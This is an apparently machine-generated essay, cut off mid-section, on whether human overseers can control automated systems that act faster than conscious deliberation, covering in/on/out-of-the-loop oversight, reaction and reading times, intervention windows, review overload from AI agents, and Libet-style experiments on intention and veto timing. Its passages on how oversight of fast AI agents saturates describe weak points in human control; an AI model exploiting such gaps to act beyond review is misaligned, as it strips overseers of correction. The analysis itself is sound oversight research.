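# Can a human overseer control actions decided faster than conscious deliberation?

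## The question, the time scales and the argument to be tested

Human oversight of an automated system means that a person, the overseer, has the job of approving, watching or stopping what the system does. Armies, carmakers, stock exchanges and companies that sell AI agents (programs that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps) all rely on it to some degree. But many of their systems act, or present actions for approval, faster than a person can think the actions through. People disagree about whether the overseer then controls these actions or only signs them off.

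Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned in his *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that human slowness may nullify our control over machines. He was arguing against the assumption that people can interfere with a machine whenever they like because they built it. For example, a car may hit a wall before the driver can see the wall, understand the danger and brake.

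Wiener worried that people might be too slow to know when to act, as well as too slow to act. In locomotor ataxia, a disorder of the nerves, the patient's muscles can be sound, but he cannot stand because he gets no report of where his limbs are. Someone in charge of a machine that works through its data faster than a person can follow is in a similar position, because the off switch works but nobody knows to press it until it is too late. Wiener's other example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with bottles he cannot sell before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner could have stopped production at any time in those six months, but he didn't know he needed to.

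### In, on and out of the loop

The usual vocabulary places the overseer relative to a "loop", the system's cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A single car can supply an example of each position, and Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, use one much like this:

- **In the loop:** the system cannot act until a person approves the action. The car asks the driver to confirm before it changes lanes.
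- **On the loop:** the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The car picks its own route, and the driver can override the choice.
- **Out of the loop:** the system acts and nobody is in a position to approve or stop the action. The car brakes in an emergency, and the braking is over before the driver could correct it.

Baum and Laux compare the first position to a gate, where the system carries out a suggestion only if the person agrees, and the second to a switch, where the system goes ahead unless the person objects within a limited time. An influential scale of automation places the switch just one level of machine authority above the gate, but the two have opposite results when the overseer is too slow, because the gate blocks the action and the switch lets it through.

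Weapons policy sorts systems in the same way. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) summarises the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons: an in-the-loop weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, an on-the-loop weapon lets operators monitor and halt an engagement, and an out-of-the-loop weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention.

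None of these labels measures how well the overseer does the job. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as "in the loop" no matter how routine it has become.

### How long people take

Human reaction time depends so much on the task that it is a poor yardstick by itself. The quickest useful response is a button press that requires no choice. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) timed 1,469 New Zealand adults who pressed a button as soon as a bull's-eye appeared on a screen (*Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*). In a companion experiment, they had 1,466 adults from the same pool of volunteers press one button for a blue P and another for any other letter or colour (*Age-related slowing of response selection and production*, 2015). Adding this choice more than doubled the reaction time, and people still pressed the wrong button about 6.5% of the time. They were also slower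 when the wrong letter shared a colour or shape with the right one, which matters for oversight because a bad action may look much like a good one.

Making sense of a scene takes far longer. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then asked them to mark on a map where the cars were at the end. Their placement of the cars stopped improving once clips reached 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgement of which cars were going faster or slower was still improving at 20 seconds. The scenes were sparse, with four or six other cars.

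People who oversee software do so mostly by reading. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies and estimated the average silent reading speed for English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, with most adults between 175 and 300. At the average speed, an overseer needs about 25 seconds to read a 100-word description of a proposed action, plus time to decide whether to allow it.

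Deliberation, in the sense of consciously weighing reasons for and against an action, has no standard duration. A rough guide is the time scale of human action that the cognitive scientist Allen Newell drew up, which MacKenzie (2026), in *Looking Back to the Future*, restates. It gives about a second to simple operations, about ten seconds to small units of a task, and minutes to hours to the tasks in its "rational" band. (The scale also has a "deliberate act" lasting a tenth of a second, an unlucky label, since nobody weighs reasons in that time.)

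Experts often decide without any such weighing. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 fire commanders, with an average of 23 years of experience, about 156 points at which they could have chosen differently. In over 80% of cases, the commander recognised a familiar type of situation and knew the usual response. Under 12% of cases showed any sign that the commander had compared options side by side. According to a USDA Forest Service account of the research, about 80% of the decisions took less than a minute. These findings rest on the commanders' memories, though mostly of incidents from the previous year.

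| What the person does | Typical time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Presses a button when something appears | 0.23 s | Woods and colleagues |
| Chooses between two buttons | 0.55 s | Woods and colleagues |
| Grasps the layout of a traffic scene | 7–12 s | Lu and colleagues |
| Judges relative speeds in that scene | 20 s or more | Lu and colleagues |
| Reads 100 words | about 25 s | worked out from Brysbaert |
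| Decides as an experienced fire commander | mostly under 1 min | USDA Forest Service |
| Weighs reasons on a task of some size | minutes to hours | MacKenzie, after Newell |

The machine times to set beside these are orders of magnitude for assumed cases, not measurements.

| What the machine does | Time | What a person could fit in |
|---|---|---|
| An interceptor battery faces a missile flying at 300 metres a second, first detected 15 km away | 50 s to impact | Grasping a simple scene, perhaps reading a short text |
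| A trading program answers a change in price | under 0.001 s | Nothing |
| A software agent runs one command, such as deleting a file | often under 1 s | A button press at best |

The interceptor, the usual example of a weapon too fast for people, is the slowest of the three. Fifty seconds is very little time to weigh reasons, but fire commanders make most of their decisions about that quickly.

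### The intervention window

What the overseer has to beat is the intervention window: the time between the first sign that an action is coming and the moment when nobody can stop or undo it any longer. An overseer can control the action in real time only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{transmit}} < W$$

where $W$ is the window and $t_{\text{transmit}}$ covers the delay before the command reaches the machine and takes hold. Wiener's bottle factory fails the condition on the first term alone. The owner's window was months long, and noticing used up all of it.

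If the interceptor battery has to fire at least 20 seconds before impact, the operator has a window of 30 seconds. Suppose the operator needs 1 second to notice the alert, 10 to understand the situation (the figure for traffic, though a radar screen may take longer) and 1 to press the button and send the command. That leaves 18 seconds to decide, which is not enough if the operator must also read a 100-word summary.

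Cars that hand control back to the driver illustrate these terms. Designers call the warning period a "time budget". Lu and colleagues report simulator results in which drivers looked up from another activity after about 0.5 seconds, had their hands on the wheel after 1.5, and had scanned the mirrors after about 3. In another study they cite, only a few drivers got safely past a hazard with 2 seconds' warning, while driving was considerably safer with 5 or 8 seconds. In a third, drivers needed at least 8 seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as when driving the car themselves.

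Drivers put their hands on the wheel before they finish checking the mirrors. The stages can therefore overlap or occur out of order, so adding up their durations overstates the time taken by a person who grabs the controls before understanding the situation. That person meets the condition in a weak sense, but the formula can't determine whether grabbing the wheel without understanding the situation amounts to control.

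The end of the window can move too, because if someone can easily reverse an action, the window stays open after the action is done. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns against relying too much on this, because emergency kill switches and rollbacks may not work on AI agents, particularly where the actions are consequential and irreversible. An overseer may have hours to decide whether to restore a file that an agent deleted from a backed-up folder, but can't undo the agent's emailing that file to a stranger.

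### Too quick, or too many

"Too fast to oversee" covers two problems. One is a single action that ends before anyone can stop it, like the emergency braking or the trading order. Here $W$ is shorter than the human times, and adding staff or training them better won't help much.

The other problem is volume. A person could check any given action, but the actions arrive too quickly for anyone to check them all. Suppose an agent describes each step in 100 words and takes a step every five seconds. That makes 720 steps an hour, and an overseer who does nothing except read gets through about 143. In general, overseers keep up only if

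$$\text{actions per second} \times \text{seconds per review} \le \text{number of overseers}$$

which in this case means six people reading without a break, for one agent.

Most recent complaints about AI agents concern volume. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe agents producing masses of intermediate actions and outputs faster than users can meaningfully review them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that people cannot approve each action as agents' chains of action grow longer and more complex, and recommends choosing the points for human decisions by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) says the mismatch is worst where one or a few people are legally responsible for many agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls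 for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for the Australian government, list oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene as one of the ways such systems fail.

The two problems call for different remedies, and one can turn into the other. If the agent that deletes files must wait for approval, the overseer can take as long as needed over each action, so no single action is too quick. But the waiting actions form a queue, and somebody wants the work done. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that effective oversight can be burdensome enough to undermine the reason for having an agent, which is that it operates by itself.

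### Control in real time and control in advance

So far "control" has meant real-time control: approving, stopping or changing a particular action before it takes effect. People also exercise advance control by fixing beforehand which actions a system may take, where, when and under what conditions. The driver who cannot interrupt emergency braking may still be able to set its sensitivity. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue that control must come from either immediate human judgement or limits that someone defined earlier. Their example of the second is the pumps of a fuel injector. People consider the engine under control even though no one watches each injection of fuel.

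Wiener drew much the same lesson, writing that when a machine's action is too "fast and irrevocable" to interrupt, people had better be quite sure beforehand that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. US weapons policy also allows people to exercise judgement in advance. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Defense Department's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander can supply that judgement by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously.

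Controlling a system through limits set in advance is also demanding. Manheim and Homewood note that if nobody is watching, the limits have to cover every situation in which they will need to apply. Engineers can do that for a fuel pump, but nobody yet knows how to do it for a general-purpose agent given changing tasks. Baum and Laux add that the person must be able to inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits, because a choice that nobody can revisit is just part of the design.

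### The argument

The pessimistic view of fast systems usually appears in compressed form. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), for instance, states that highly autonomous systems typically run at speeds beyond human reaction times, and that this will make real-time monitoring impossible. Spelled out, the reasoning goes:

1. Control of an action requires the power to stop it by a conscious decision.
2. Such a decision needs a minimum time.
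3. Fast systems leave less than that time.
4. So the overseer of a fast system has no control over what it does.

The argument should rest on the longer times in the lower half of the human table, not on reaction times, because a system could be slower than anyone's reactions and still leave no time for a real decision. Even then, it covers only part of what can go wrong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats time as one of four things a reviewer needs: time, evidence she can use, permission to intervene and some way to change what happens. An overseer with plenty of time but no authority to intervene still has no control. And if "control" in the conclusion includes advance control, (4) does not follow from the premises unless (1) also holds for advance control, which is far from obvious.

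People ought to be able to meet the standard set in premise (1). Experiments on conscious intention bear on whether they do. If ordinary movements begin before people are aware of deciding to make them, (1) may imply that people do not control those movements. Criminal law provides another test of the premise, first in its treatment of voluntary acts and automatism (movement without voluntary control, as in a convulsion), then in its treatment of earlier choices and split-second decisions. Philosophical accounts of control without deliberation challenge the premise directly.

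Premise (2) depends on how late a person can cancel, or veto, an action already in preparation. Experiments have looked for this point of no return.

Premise (3) is a claim about actual systems and the people assigned to them. It can be tested where people approve an AI agent's actions one by one and the difficulty is volume, and where they supervise vehicles, weapons or markets with a stop button and have little time to intervene. Delays and automatic stops also bear on (3) because they change how much time is available. Limits set in advance test whether (4) follows from the premises. This matters in practice for what the rules demand of overseers and whom people blame after an accident, since a duty to oversee effectively makes little sense if (4) is true.

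## Conscious intention: when people become aware of deciding to act

An overseer who presses "approve" or "stop" makes a small voluntary movement. Most people assume that they consciously decide to make such a movement before the finger moves. Premise (1), which ties control to conscious decisions, relies on this assumption. If it is wrong, overseers do not meet the premise's standard of control even when moving their own hands, and it would be odd to require them to meet it when controlling machines.

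### Libet's experiment

In 1965 Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke discovered the readiness potential, a slow electrical change over the brain's motor areas that begins a second or more before a person makes a voluntary movement. In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) investigated whether people also become aware of wanting to move that early.

They tested six students, one of whom gave signals too weak to be very useful. Each student sat in a reclining chair and watched a spot of light travel round a dial like the second hand of a clock, but in 2.56 seconds instead of 60. A "second" on this dial therefore lasted about 43 milliseconds (ms). After one full turn, the student flexed the fingers or wrist of the right hand whenever he or she felt like it. The instructions were to let the urge "appear on its own at any time", without planning.

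Electrodes on the forearm detected when the muscle became active, and that moment served as time zero. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, which is too faint to measure reliably in a single movement, so the researchers averaged the recordings from 40 movements at a time.

A few seconds after each movement, the student recalled where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Libet and colleagues called this time W. In other runs, the students reported when they felt themselves move (M) or when they felt a faint electrical pulse on the hand (S). The researchers knew exactly when each pulse came, so they could use S to measure how far off the students' clock readings were.

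On average, W came 204 ms before the muscle became active. In runs where students reported planning none of the 40 movements, the readiness potential began about 535 ms before the muscle became active and about 340 ms before W. In runs where they recalled some planning, it began about 800 ms before W.

In the control reports, students placed the pulse 47 ms before it happened and their own movement 86 ms before the muscle was active. Subtracting the pulse error puts W at roughly 150 ms before the movement, which widens the gap between brain activity and awareness.

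Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain usually starts a spontaneous voluntary act unconsciously. They allowed that a person might still consciously veto the act in the time between becoming aware of the intention and acting. They also noted that their evidence did not rule out conscious initiation when someone deliberates before acting. People have cited the result in arguments about free will and responsibility ever since, often without mentioning the reservation about deliberation.

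These results come from only five students, who differed a lot. One student's average W ranged from 54 to 188 ms before movement across runs, and another's ranged from 208 to 422 ms. Still, the averaged readiness potential began before the average W in every run the researchers could compare, so the order of events was much more stable than the intervals between them.

### Random drift that looks like preparation

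Libet's conclusion that the decision to move precedes awareness depends on the assumption that the onset of the readiness potential marks that decision. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, explained the potential differently. The students had no reason to move at one moment rather than another, but they knew they had to move fairly soon. They could do this if their brains raised motor activity close to the level that triggers a movement, and random fluctuations then pushed it past that level.

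The model behind this idea is a leaky stochastic accumulator, a running total that gains from a steady input, loses some of what it holds and jitters at random. In its standard form, activity $x$ changes in each short time step $\Delta t$ by

$$\Delta x = (I - kx)\,\Delta t + c\,\xi\sqrt{\Delta t}$$

Here $I$ is a constant push from the general instruction to move at some point, $k$ is the leak, $\xi$ is a fresh random number at each step (drawn from a bell curve centered on zero) and $c$ sets the size of the noise. The person moves when $x$ crosses a threshold. Without noise, $x$ would level off at $I/k$. If that level is below the threshold, only a chance run of upward fluctuations can carry $x$ across. Because each step starts from where the last one ended, $x$ wanders up and down in long swings.

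The slow ramp then comes from the averaging. Suppose someone takes the records of every time a river flooded, lines them up at the moment the water spilled over the bank, and averages the water level over the days before. The average will rise smoothly towards the top of the bank, because every record ends there and the water rises gradually. The records leave out the many times the water rose and sank again without a flood. It would be a mistake to treat the start of the averaged rise as the moment the flood became inevitable. Researchers who average brain recordings backwards from a movement select their data in the same way.

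On this account, the decision happens when the threshold is crossed, which Schurger and colleagues place about 150 ms before the movement. When they repeated Libet's task, people reported feeling the urge to move an average of 152 ms before moving. The two times nearly match, so the long gap between an unconscious decision and awareness of it more or less disappears.

Libet and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection. They replied that a random process would still need something to bias it when the readiness potential begins, so the brain would still start the act unconsciously. The accumulator model needs no such event, because the bias is present from early in the trial. The later rise appears because the average includes only the fluctuations that ended in a movement.

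Schurger and colleagues tested the model in two ways. First, they chose its settings to match how long people waited before moving, and found that the same settings also reproduced the shape of the early readiness potential. Then they interrupted people with clicks at random times and told them to press a button as soon as they heard one. If activity is always drifting, the fastest presses should come when it was already near the threshold. As predicted, the negative drift in the half-second before the click was stronger for the fastest third of presses than for the slowest third. This drift could not have been preparation for the click, because people could not predict when it would come.

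In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) let people waiting for a visual target skip ahead when they chose, and in other blocks told them when to skip. Brain activity became more similar from trial to trial before the skips that people chose themselves, and the accumulator model reproduced this only when the researchers assumed that its noise shrinks beforehand. That looks more like preparation than pure drift, so the question remains open.

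In *Suppress Me if You Can*, Schultze-Kraft, Jonany and colleagues (2021) showed 19 people a score for the size of their readiness potential after each of about 300 pedal presses and asked them to lower it. They found no evidence that any participant could. They suggest that the potential is an involuntary part of voluntary action, but the drift account would also predict this failure, because any movement that starts when activity reaches a threshold will follow a rise in that activity, whatever the person tries.

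Activity recorded inside the brain, rather than at the scalp, also precedes the moment when people report deciding to move. *Free Will and Neuroscience* (Lavazza, 2016) describes recordings by Fried and colleagues from 1,019 single neurons in 12 people. Using 256 of these neurons, in a motor area near the top of the brain, the researchers could predict an impending decision with over 80% accuracy 700 ms before the person reported making it. This result is harder to attribute to averaging, because the predictions concerned single movements. However, the activity may only show that a movement has become more likely, not that the person has already decided to make it.

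### Reading one's intentions off a clock

All of these comparisons need a time for the conscious intention, which people report by remembering where a moving spot was. *Decoding time from space* (Han, Steinborn and Cao, 2026) traces the method to Wilhelm Wundt, a founder of experimental psychology, who used it long before Libet to study how attention distorts the perceived time of events. People tend to remember a moving object as further along its path than it was. An experimenter can measure the error for a sound or a touch, but nobody has an independent record of when an urge began. Libet's correction for the pulse therefore works only if people misjudge the time of an urge in the same way as the time of a touch on the hand.

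Even the clock's design affects when people report intending to act. In *Manipulations of Libet clock parameters affect intention timing awareness* (Ivanof, Terhune and colleagues, 2022), 25 people pressed a key at will while the clock hand went round in 1.28, 2.56 or 5.12 seconds. With the fastest clock, they reported that their intentions came later, closer to the press. They reported earlier intentions when the dial had very few marks than when it was blank or had the usual marks. The marks probably changed people's reports rather than when their intentions formed.

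Events after an act can also change when people report having intended it. Lavazza describes an experiment in which Lau and colleagues applied a magnetic pulse to a motor area 200 ms after people had moved, and people then reported an earlier time for their intention. In another, by Banks and Isham, a button press produced a tone after a delay of 5 to 60 ms. The longer the delay, the later people said they had intended to press, though they did not notice the delay. They seem to have inferred the time of their intention partly from when they thought they had acted.

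People can be wrong about whether they decided at all. In a study that Lavazza also reviews, Kühn and Brass had people press a button as fast as possible when a letter appeared. On some trials a signal then told them to stop, and on others a signal let them choose whether to press or hold back. People sometimes said they had chosen to press when their reaction times showed that they had failed to stop.

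Guggisberg and Mottaz (2013), in *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*, argue that awareness of an intention builds up gradually rather than arising at a single moment. In their view, the clock method captures only the last stage, so early brain activity may reflect conscious deliberation that has not yet reached a decision. They also cite several studies in which the readiness potential began earlier when people had to pay attention to their decisions. If so, the clock task interferes with both of the times Libet compared, the start of the readiness potential and the reported time of intention.

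Researchers can also study intention without a clock, by interrupting people and asking. In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) had people press the spacebar at a time of their choosing, and on about half the trials sounded a tone first. At the tone, people had to hold still and then say whether they had already been preparing to move. Earlier studies of this kind had found a readiness potential before the interruption when people answered yes. Gavenas and colleagues did not find one when they excluded trials where the tone came too late and people pressed anyway, but it reappeared when they counted those trials as "yes". They conclude that the early readiness potential does not mark the start of a conscious intention. However, this method also requires researchers to make choices about timing. Gavenas and colleagues took 200 ms before a movement as the last moment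 at which people can cancel it, while *Action fluency and conscious intention* (2026) discards tones that fell after a cut-off some 600 to 800 ms before the movement.

### Do the original timings hold?

Wolpe and Rowe (2014) point out in *Beyond the "urge to move"* that many laboratories have replicated Libet's main result, but they also stress how differently individuals use the clock. The size of the gap between the start of a decision and awareness of it depends on which brain signal researchers treat as the start.

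| Experiment | What people chose | Reported intention (before movement) | Brain signal (before movement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libet and colleagues, unplanned movements | When to flex the wrist | 192 ms | Readiness potential, 535 ms |
| Haggard and Eimer, in Guggisberg and Mottaz | Left or right hand | about 350 ms | Difference between the two sides of the brain, about 800 ms |
| Guggisberg's own group, in Guggisberg and Mottaz | Left or right hand | 255 ms | Fast rhythms in the motor cortex, 194 ms |

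Haggard and Eimer's result is the best support for Libet here. Their signal shows which hand the brain is preparing to move, so it is more specific than the readiness potential. It also came earlier on trials where people reported an earlier intention, whereas the readiness potential did not. But the fast rhythms in the last row, which also distinguish left from right, show no sign that the brain chose a hand before people were aware of choosing it. The motor cortex began to favour one hand at about the time people said they had chosen it, and the 61 ms difference between the average times is well within the error.

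Researchers using brain scans have predicted choices much further ahead. Guggisberg and Mottaz report that Soon and colleagues could predict which button people would choose up to 7 seconds before those people were aware of choosing. The predictions were right only 55 to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That accuracy is as consistent with a slight early leaning as with a finished decision.

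### Choices that matter

In Libet's experiment, it made no difference when the students moved their wrists. He designed the task that way to keep outside influences from controlling the act, but this makes it a poor model of decisions people make for reasons.

Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, compared the two kinds of choice directly. People first rated 50 charitable causes, then saw pairs of them and pressed a left or right key. In some blocks, the key press determined which charity would receive $1,000. In the others, each charity would receive $500 whatever the person pressed. The screens and finger movements were the same in both conditions, and people had to respond as soon as they had decided.

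The researchers analysed data from 18 people, who took an average of 2.33 seconds to make consequential choices and 0.99 seconds to make arbitrary ones. Their consequential choices matched their earlier ratings 91% of the time, compared with 52% for arbitrary choices, which is close to chance.

Maoz and colleagues found a clear readiness potential before the arbitrary presses but none before the consequential ones. Individually, 14 of the 18 people showed a significant slope of the expected kind before arbitrary choices, and only 5 did before consequential ones. The difference in speed does not seem to explain this, because the pattern held when the researchers compared each person's faster consequential choices with their slower arbitrary ones. A more specific signal, which shows the brain preparing one hand rather than the other, was the same in both conditions.

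The potential's absence in one condition is less certain than its presence in the other. One statistical test was inconclusive about whether it was missing or just weak, and another gave moderate evidence that it was missing. But even a much weaker potential is a problem for Libet's interpretation, because people had to prepare a movement in both conditions.

Maoz and colleagues explain the result by extending the accumulator model. In their version, arbitrary choices are determined by a process that adds up noise, and consequential choices by one that adds up how much the person values each option. In their fitted model of the easy consequential choices, the push towards the preferred charity was almost four times as strong as the push towards the other (0.23 against 0.06). In the easy arbitrary choices, the two pushes were nearly equal (0.24 and 0.21), and the noise was almost three times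 as large as in the consequential ones.

These results do not prove that consciousness causes considered decisions. Maoz and colleagues say so, and they did not ask people when they became aware of deciding. Some brain activity must also come before a considered choice, unless decisions come from outside the brain. But after this experiment, we can no longer assume that what holds for an idle movement of the wrist also holds for a choice about $1,000.

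### The overseer's button press

If an investigator asks an operator after an accident when she decided to press "stop", her answer may be off by a tenth of a second or more, and an alarm that sounded just after the press could shift it. An error of that size hardly matters for the interceptor crew with a 30-second window, but for a car that brakes by itself, it could be as large as the interval in dispute. A log of when the alert appeared and when the operator pressed the button is better evidence, but it gives only the total time she took to notice, understand, decide and act, not how much of it she spent deciding.

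Kühn and Brass's result is more troubling than an error of a tenth of a second, because an operator may sincerely say that she chose to let an action go ahead when she actually tried to stop it too late. Their subjects pressed buttons in response to letters, so trained operators could make such mistakes at a quite different rate. Even so, an overseer's own account is weak evidence that she made a decision within the window.

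Spontaneous finger movements do little to support the larger worry that people fail the standard in premise (1) even when moving their own hands. An overseer normally responds to a prompt, has reasons for and against, and knows that something depends on the answer. Such decisions are closer to the $1,000 choices than to Libet's task.

Someone approving the hundredth similar request of the day may press the key in about a second without the content making any difference, much as people did in the charity experiment when both charities would get $500 anyway. In a log, this press would look the same as one that did depend on the content. The researchers in the charity experiment could tell the two kinds of choice apart because they could check whether the choices followed people's earlier ratings.

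By Libet's figures, people become aware of the urge to move about 150 to 200 ms before they move, even for a quick, unreasoned press. Whether this helps them control the action depends on how late they can still cancel it.

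## The veto: how late a person can cancel an action

Libet thought that a person who becomes aware of an urge to move can still block the movement before the muscles contract. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* gives the example of someone who feels an urge to hit another person and suppresses it. This "free veto" would preserve some of our moral responsibility, but not all of it, because doing the right thing often requires acting as well as holding back.

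Premise (2) holds that a conscious decision to stop needs a minimum time. That minimum may be very short if people can cancel their own movements almost until they make them. Libet's main experiment could not show how late people can cancel a movement, because it timed only movements that people made.

### A duel with a computer

In 2016 a Berlin group led by Matthias Schultze-Kraft had a computer predict people's movements and tell them to stop, to test how late they could cancel. Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues (2016), in *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, describe the experiment as a duel. Each of ten people faced a light on a screen and a button on the floor. They won a point for pressing the button with a foot while the light was green and lost one for pressing it after the light turned red. Lavazza adds that they could press whenever they wanted after about two seconds. The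 movement counted as starting when electrodes on the calf detected muscle activity.

In the first stage, the light turned red at random times. The researchers used brain recordings from this stage to train a program to recognise the activity that comes before a press, such as the readiness potential. In the second and third stages, the program analysed brain signals continuously and turned the light red when it predicted a press. On 40% of trials in these stages, it recorded when it predicted a press but left the light green, so the researchers could see what people did without interruption.

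The interrupted trials could end in four ways. The shares are approximate, and the bottom row shows what remains after subtracting the others.

| What happened | Red light at random | Red light on prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The person pressed while the light was green | 2 in 3 | 1 in 3 |
| The person pressed after the light turned red | very rare | 20% |
| The calf muscle became active, but the person did not press | very rare | 15% |
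| The light turned red and the person showed no sign of moving | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 |

The bottom row is ambiguous because some of these people may have cancelled a movement before the muscle became active, but the program may also have turned the light red when nobody was about to move. Two findings suggest that at least some were real cancellations. When the program left the light green, many of its predictions came more than 200 ms before a movement, so it could detect preparation that early. When it turned the light red that early, people hardly ever went on to move. A separate sign of preparation, a weakening of certain brain rhythms, also appeared in these trials but not in trials where the red light had come at random.

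Blankertz and colleagues put the point of no return at about 200 ms before the muscle became active. People who saw the red light before then could stay still, even though the readiness potential had begun more than a second before movement. When the light came later, they could not avoid starting to move, but they sometimes stopped the foot before it pressed the button. In the great majority of presses that lost a point, the light had turned red only after the muscle was active.

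The readiness potential therefore doesn't commit a person to moving. The 200 ms figure is rough because the researchers pooled ten people's results and sorted them into 100 ms intervals. Blankertz and colleagues also expect the limit to vary between movements, and say it may be impossible to tell in a single case whether someone has passed it.

In a driving simulator, a program that used brain and muscle signals could have started emergency braking about 130 ms before the driver did, which saves 3.66 metres at 100 km/h. But the driver may change her mind in that time, for example if she sees that she should steer round the obstacle instead. Blankertz and colleagues therefore advise against using such signals to trigger critical actions, and they would be even less suitable for firing a weapon than for braking.

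### Tones instead of lights

Matsuhashi and Hallett had already estimated the point of no return in 2008, without predicting movements. Verbaarschot, Haselager and Farquhar (2019) explain the method in *Probing for Intentions: Why Clocks Do Not Provide the Only Measurement of Time*. People moved a hand whenever they liked while tones sounded at random times. If they were already intending to move when they heard a tone, they had to cancel the movement; otherwise, they had to ignore the tone.

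Matsuhashi and Hallett then looked at when tones had sounded before each completed movement. Few had sounded in one period before the movement, because a tone then usually made people cancel. Tones were more frequent again just before the movement, when people heard them too late to stop. They estimated that people could cancel until about 130 ms before the movement.

Their estimate is 70 ms later than the one from the duel. This might be because one task used tones and hand movements and the other used lights and foot movements. The tones may also affect the behaviour they are supposed to measure. Verbaarschot and colleagues compared 16 people's results with and without tones and found that people acted about 300 ms sooner with the tones, although the brain's preparation looked the same.

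It isn't clear that either limit leaves enough time for Libet's veto. By the clock method, people become aware of the urge to move about 150 to 200 ms before the movement. That is too late if they can't cancel during the last 200 ms, and it leaves them only about 20 to 70 ms if the limit is 130 ms. Matsuhashi and Hallett's method also dates the intention itself, from the start of the gap, to around 1.5 seconds before the movement, which would leave ample time for a veto. However, Gavenas and colleagues point out that the method assumes people can tell instantly whether they are preparing to move. If this takes them 300 ms, the method dates the intention 300 ms too early.

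Both limits also include the time people need to perceive a light or a tone. A person who changes her mind on her own has no signal to wait for, so she might be able to cancel later than either experiment suggests. This kind of veto is much harder to time, because there is no signal or movement to measure from.

### Does a veto have unconscious causes?

If unconscious brain activity starts our movements, it might start our vetoes too. According to *Predict or classify*, Libet disagreed and treated the veto as control by the conscious mind, uncorrelated with brain activity. In *New paper on “free won’t” and its relevance to “free will”* (2016), the blog Why Evolution Is True objects that cancelling a decision is itself a decision, so it could have the same kind of physical causes, and brain scans might predict it just as well.

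In *There Is No Free Won't*, Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013) looked for such causes. They analysed brain recordings from 13 people who responded to coloured circles. Depending on the colour, people had to press a key at once, press it after the shortest possible delay, not press it, or choose freely between pressing at once and delaying. The researchers made pressing at once the most common instruction and paid for fast presses on those trials, so that people would have a press ready and need to hold it back.

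On the free trials, brain activity between 150 and 50 ms before the circle appeared was stronger, on average, when people went on to press quickly than when they delayed. People did not yet know that they would have a choice, so Filevich and colleagues suggest that last-moment decisions to hold back may depend on unconscious preparation.

This evidence supports less than the paper's title claims. When people chose freely, they only delayed a press and never cancelled one. The researchers also inferred these choices from how fast people pressed. They counted the slower half of each person's free presses as decisions to delay, but some may just have been slow. In the click experiment by Schurger and colleagues, people pressed fastest when their brain activity had already drifted towards the threshold. Similar drift could produce a difference between fast and slow presses here without any decision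 to hold back. Comparing the free presses with instructed ones might expose such an effect, but Filevich and colleagues assumed that a clear instruction would override small fluctuations.

Even if every veto has unconscious causes, it may still be a form of control. *Predict or classify* keeps the veto but rejects Libet's separation of mind and brain. In its model, particular brain networks can block a decision from becoming a movement. The model assumes, but does not demonstrate, that these networks do so independently of the process that produced the decision.

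Premise (1) requires a conscious decision to affect whether the act goes ahead, but that decision can itself have causes in the brain. A veto without such causes would have no connection to what the person had seen, remembered or cared about, and it is hard to see why this would give her more control.

People in the duel had agreed beforehand to stop when a red light came on, so the duel is poor evidence for a *free* veto and doesn't settle the dispute. It is a better model of an overseer, who usually stops something because of what has just appeared on a screen.

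### The race between going and stopping

Psychologists usually study stopping on command with the stop-signal task. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard version. People press a left or right key as quickly as they can to match an arrow. On about a quarter of trials, a stop signal replaces the arrow after a short delay, and they must try not to press.

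When someone stops successfully, there is no press to time. Logan and Cowan found a way round this in 1984 by treating the task as a race between two processes in the same person. The arrow starts a go process, the stop signal starts a stop process, and whichever finishes first determines what happens. The press escapes if

$$T_{\text{go}} < D + S$$

where $T_{\text{go}}$ is the time the go process takes, $D$ is the delay between the arrow and the stop signal, and $S$ is the stop-signal reaction time, the time the person needs to cancel.

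*Towards Conceptual Clarification of Proactive Inhibitory Control* (van den Wildenberg, Ridderinkhof and Wylie, 2022) gives a worked example. The stop signal comes 100 ms after the arrow, and a person fails to stop half the time. The presses she fails to stop must be the faster half. If her median response time on trials without a stop signal is 300 ms, the stop process must finish 300 ms after the arrow. It started at 100 ms, so it took 200 ms.

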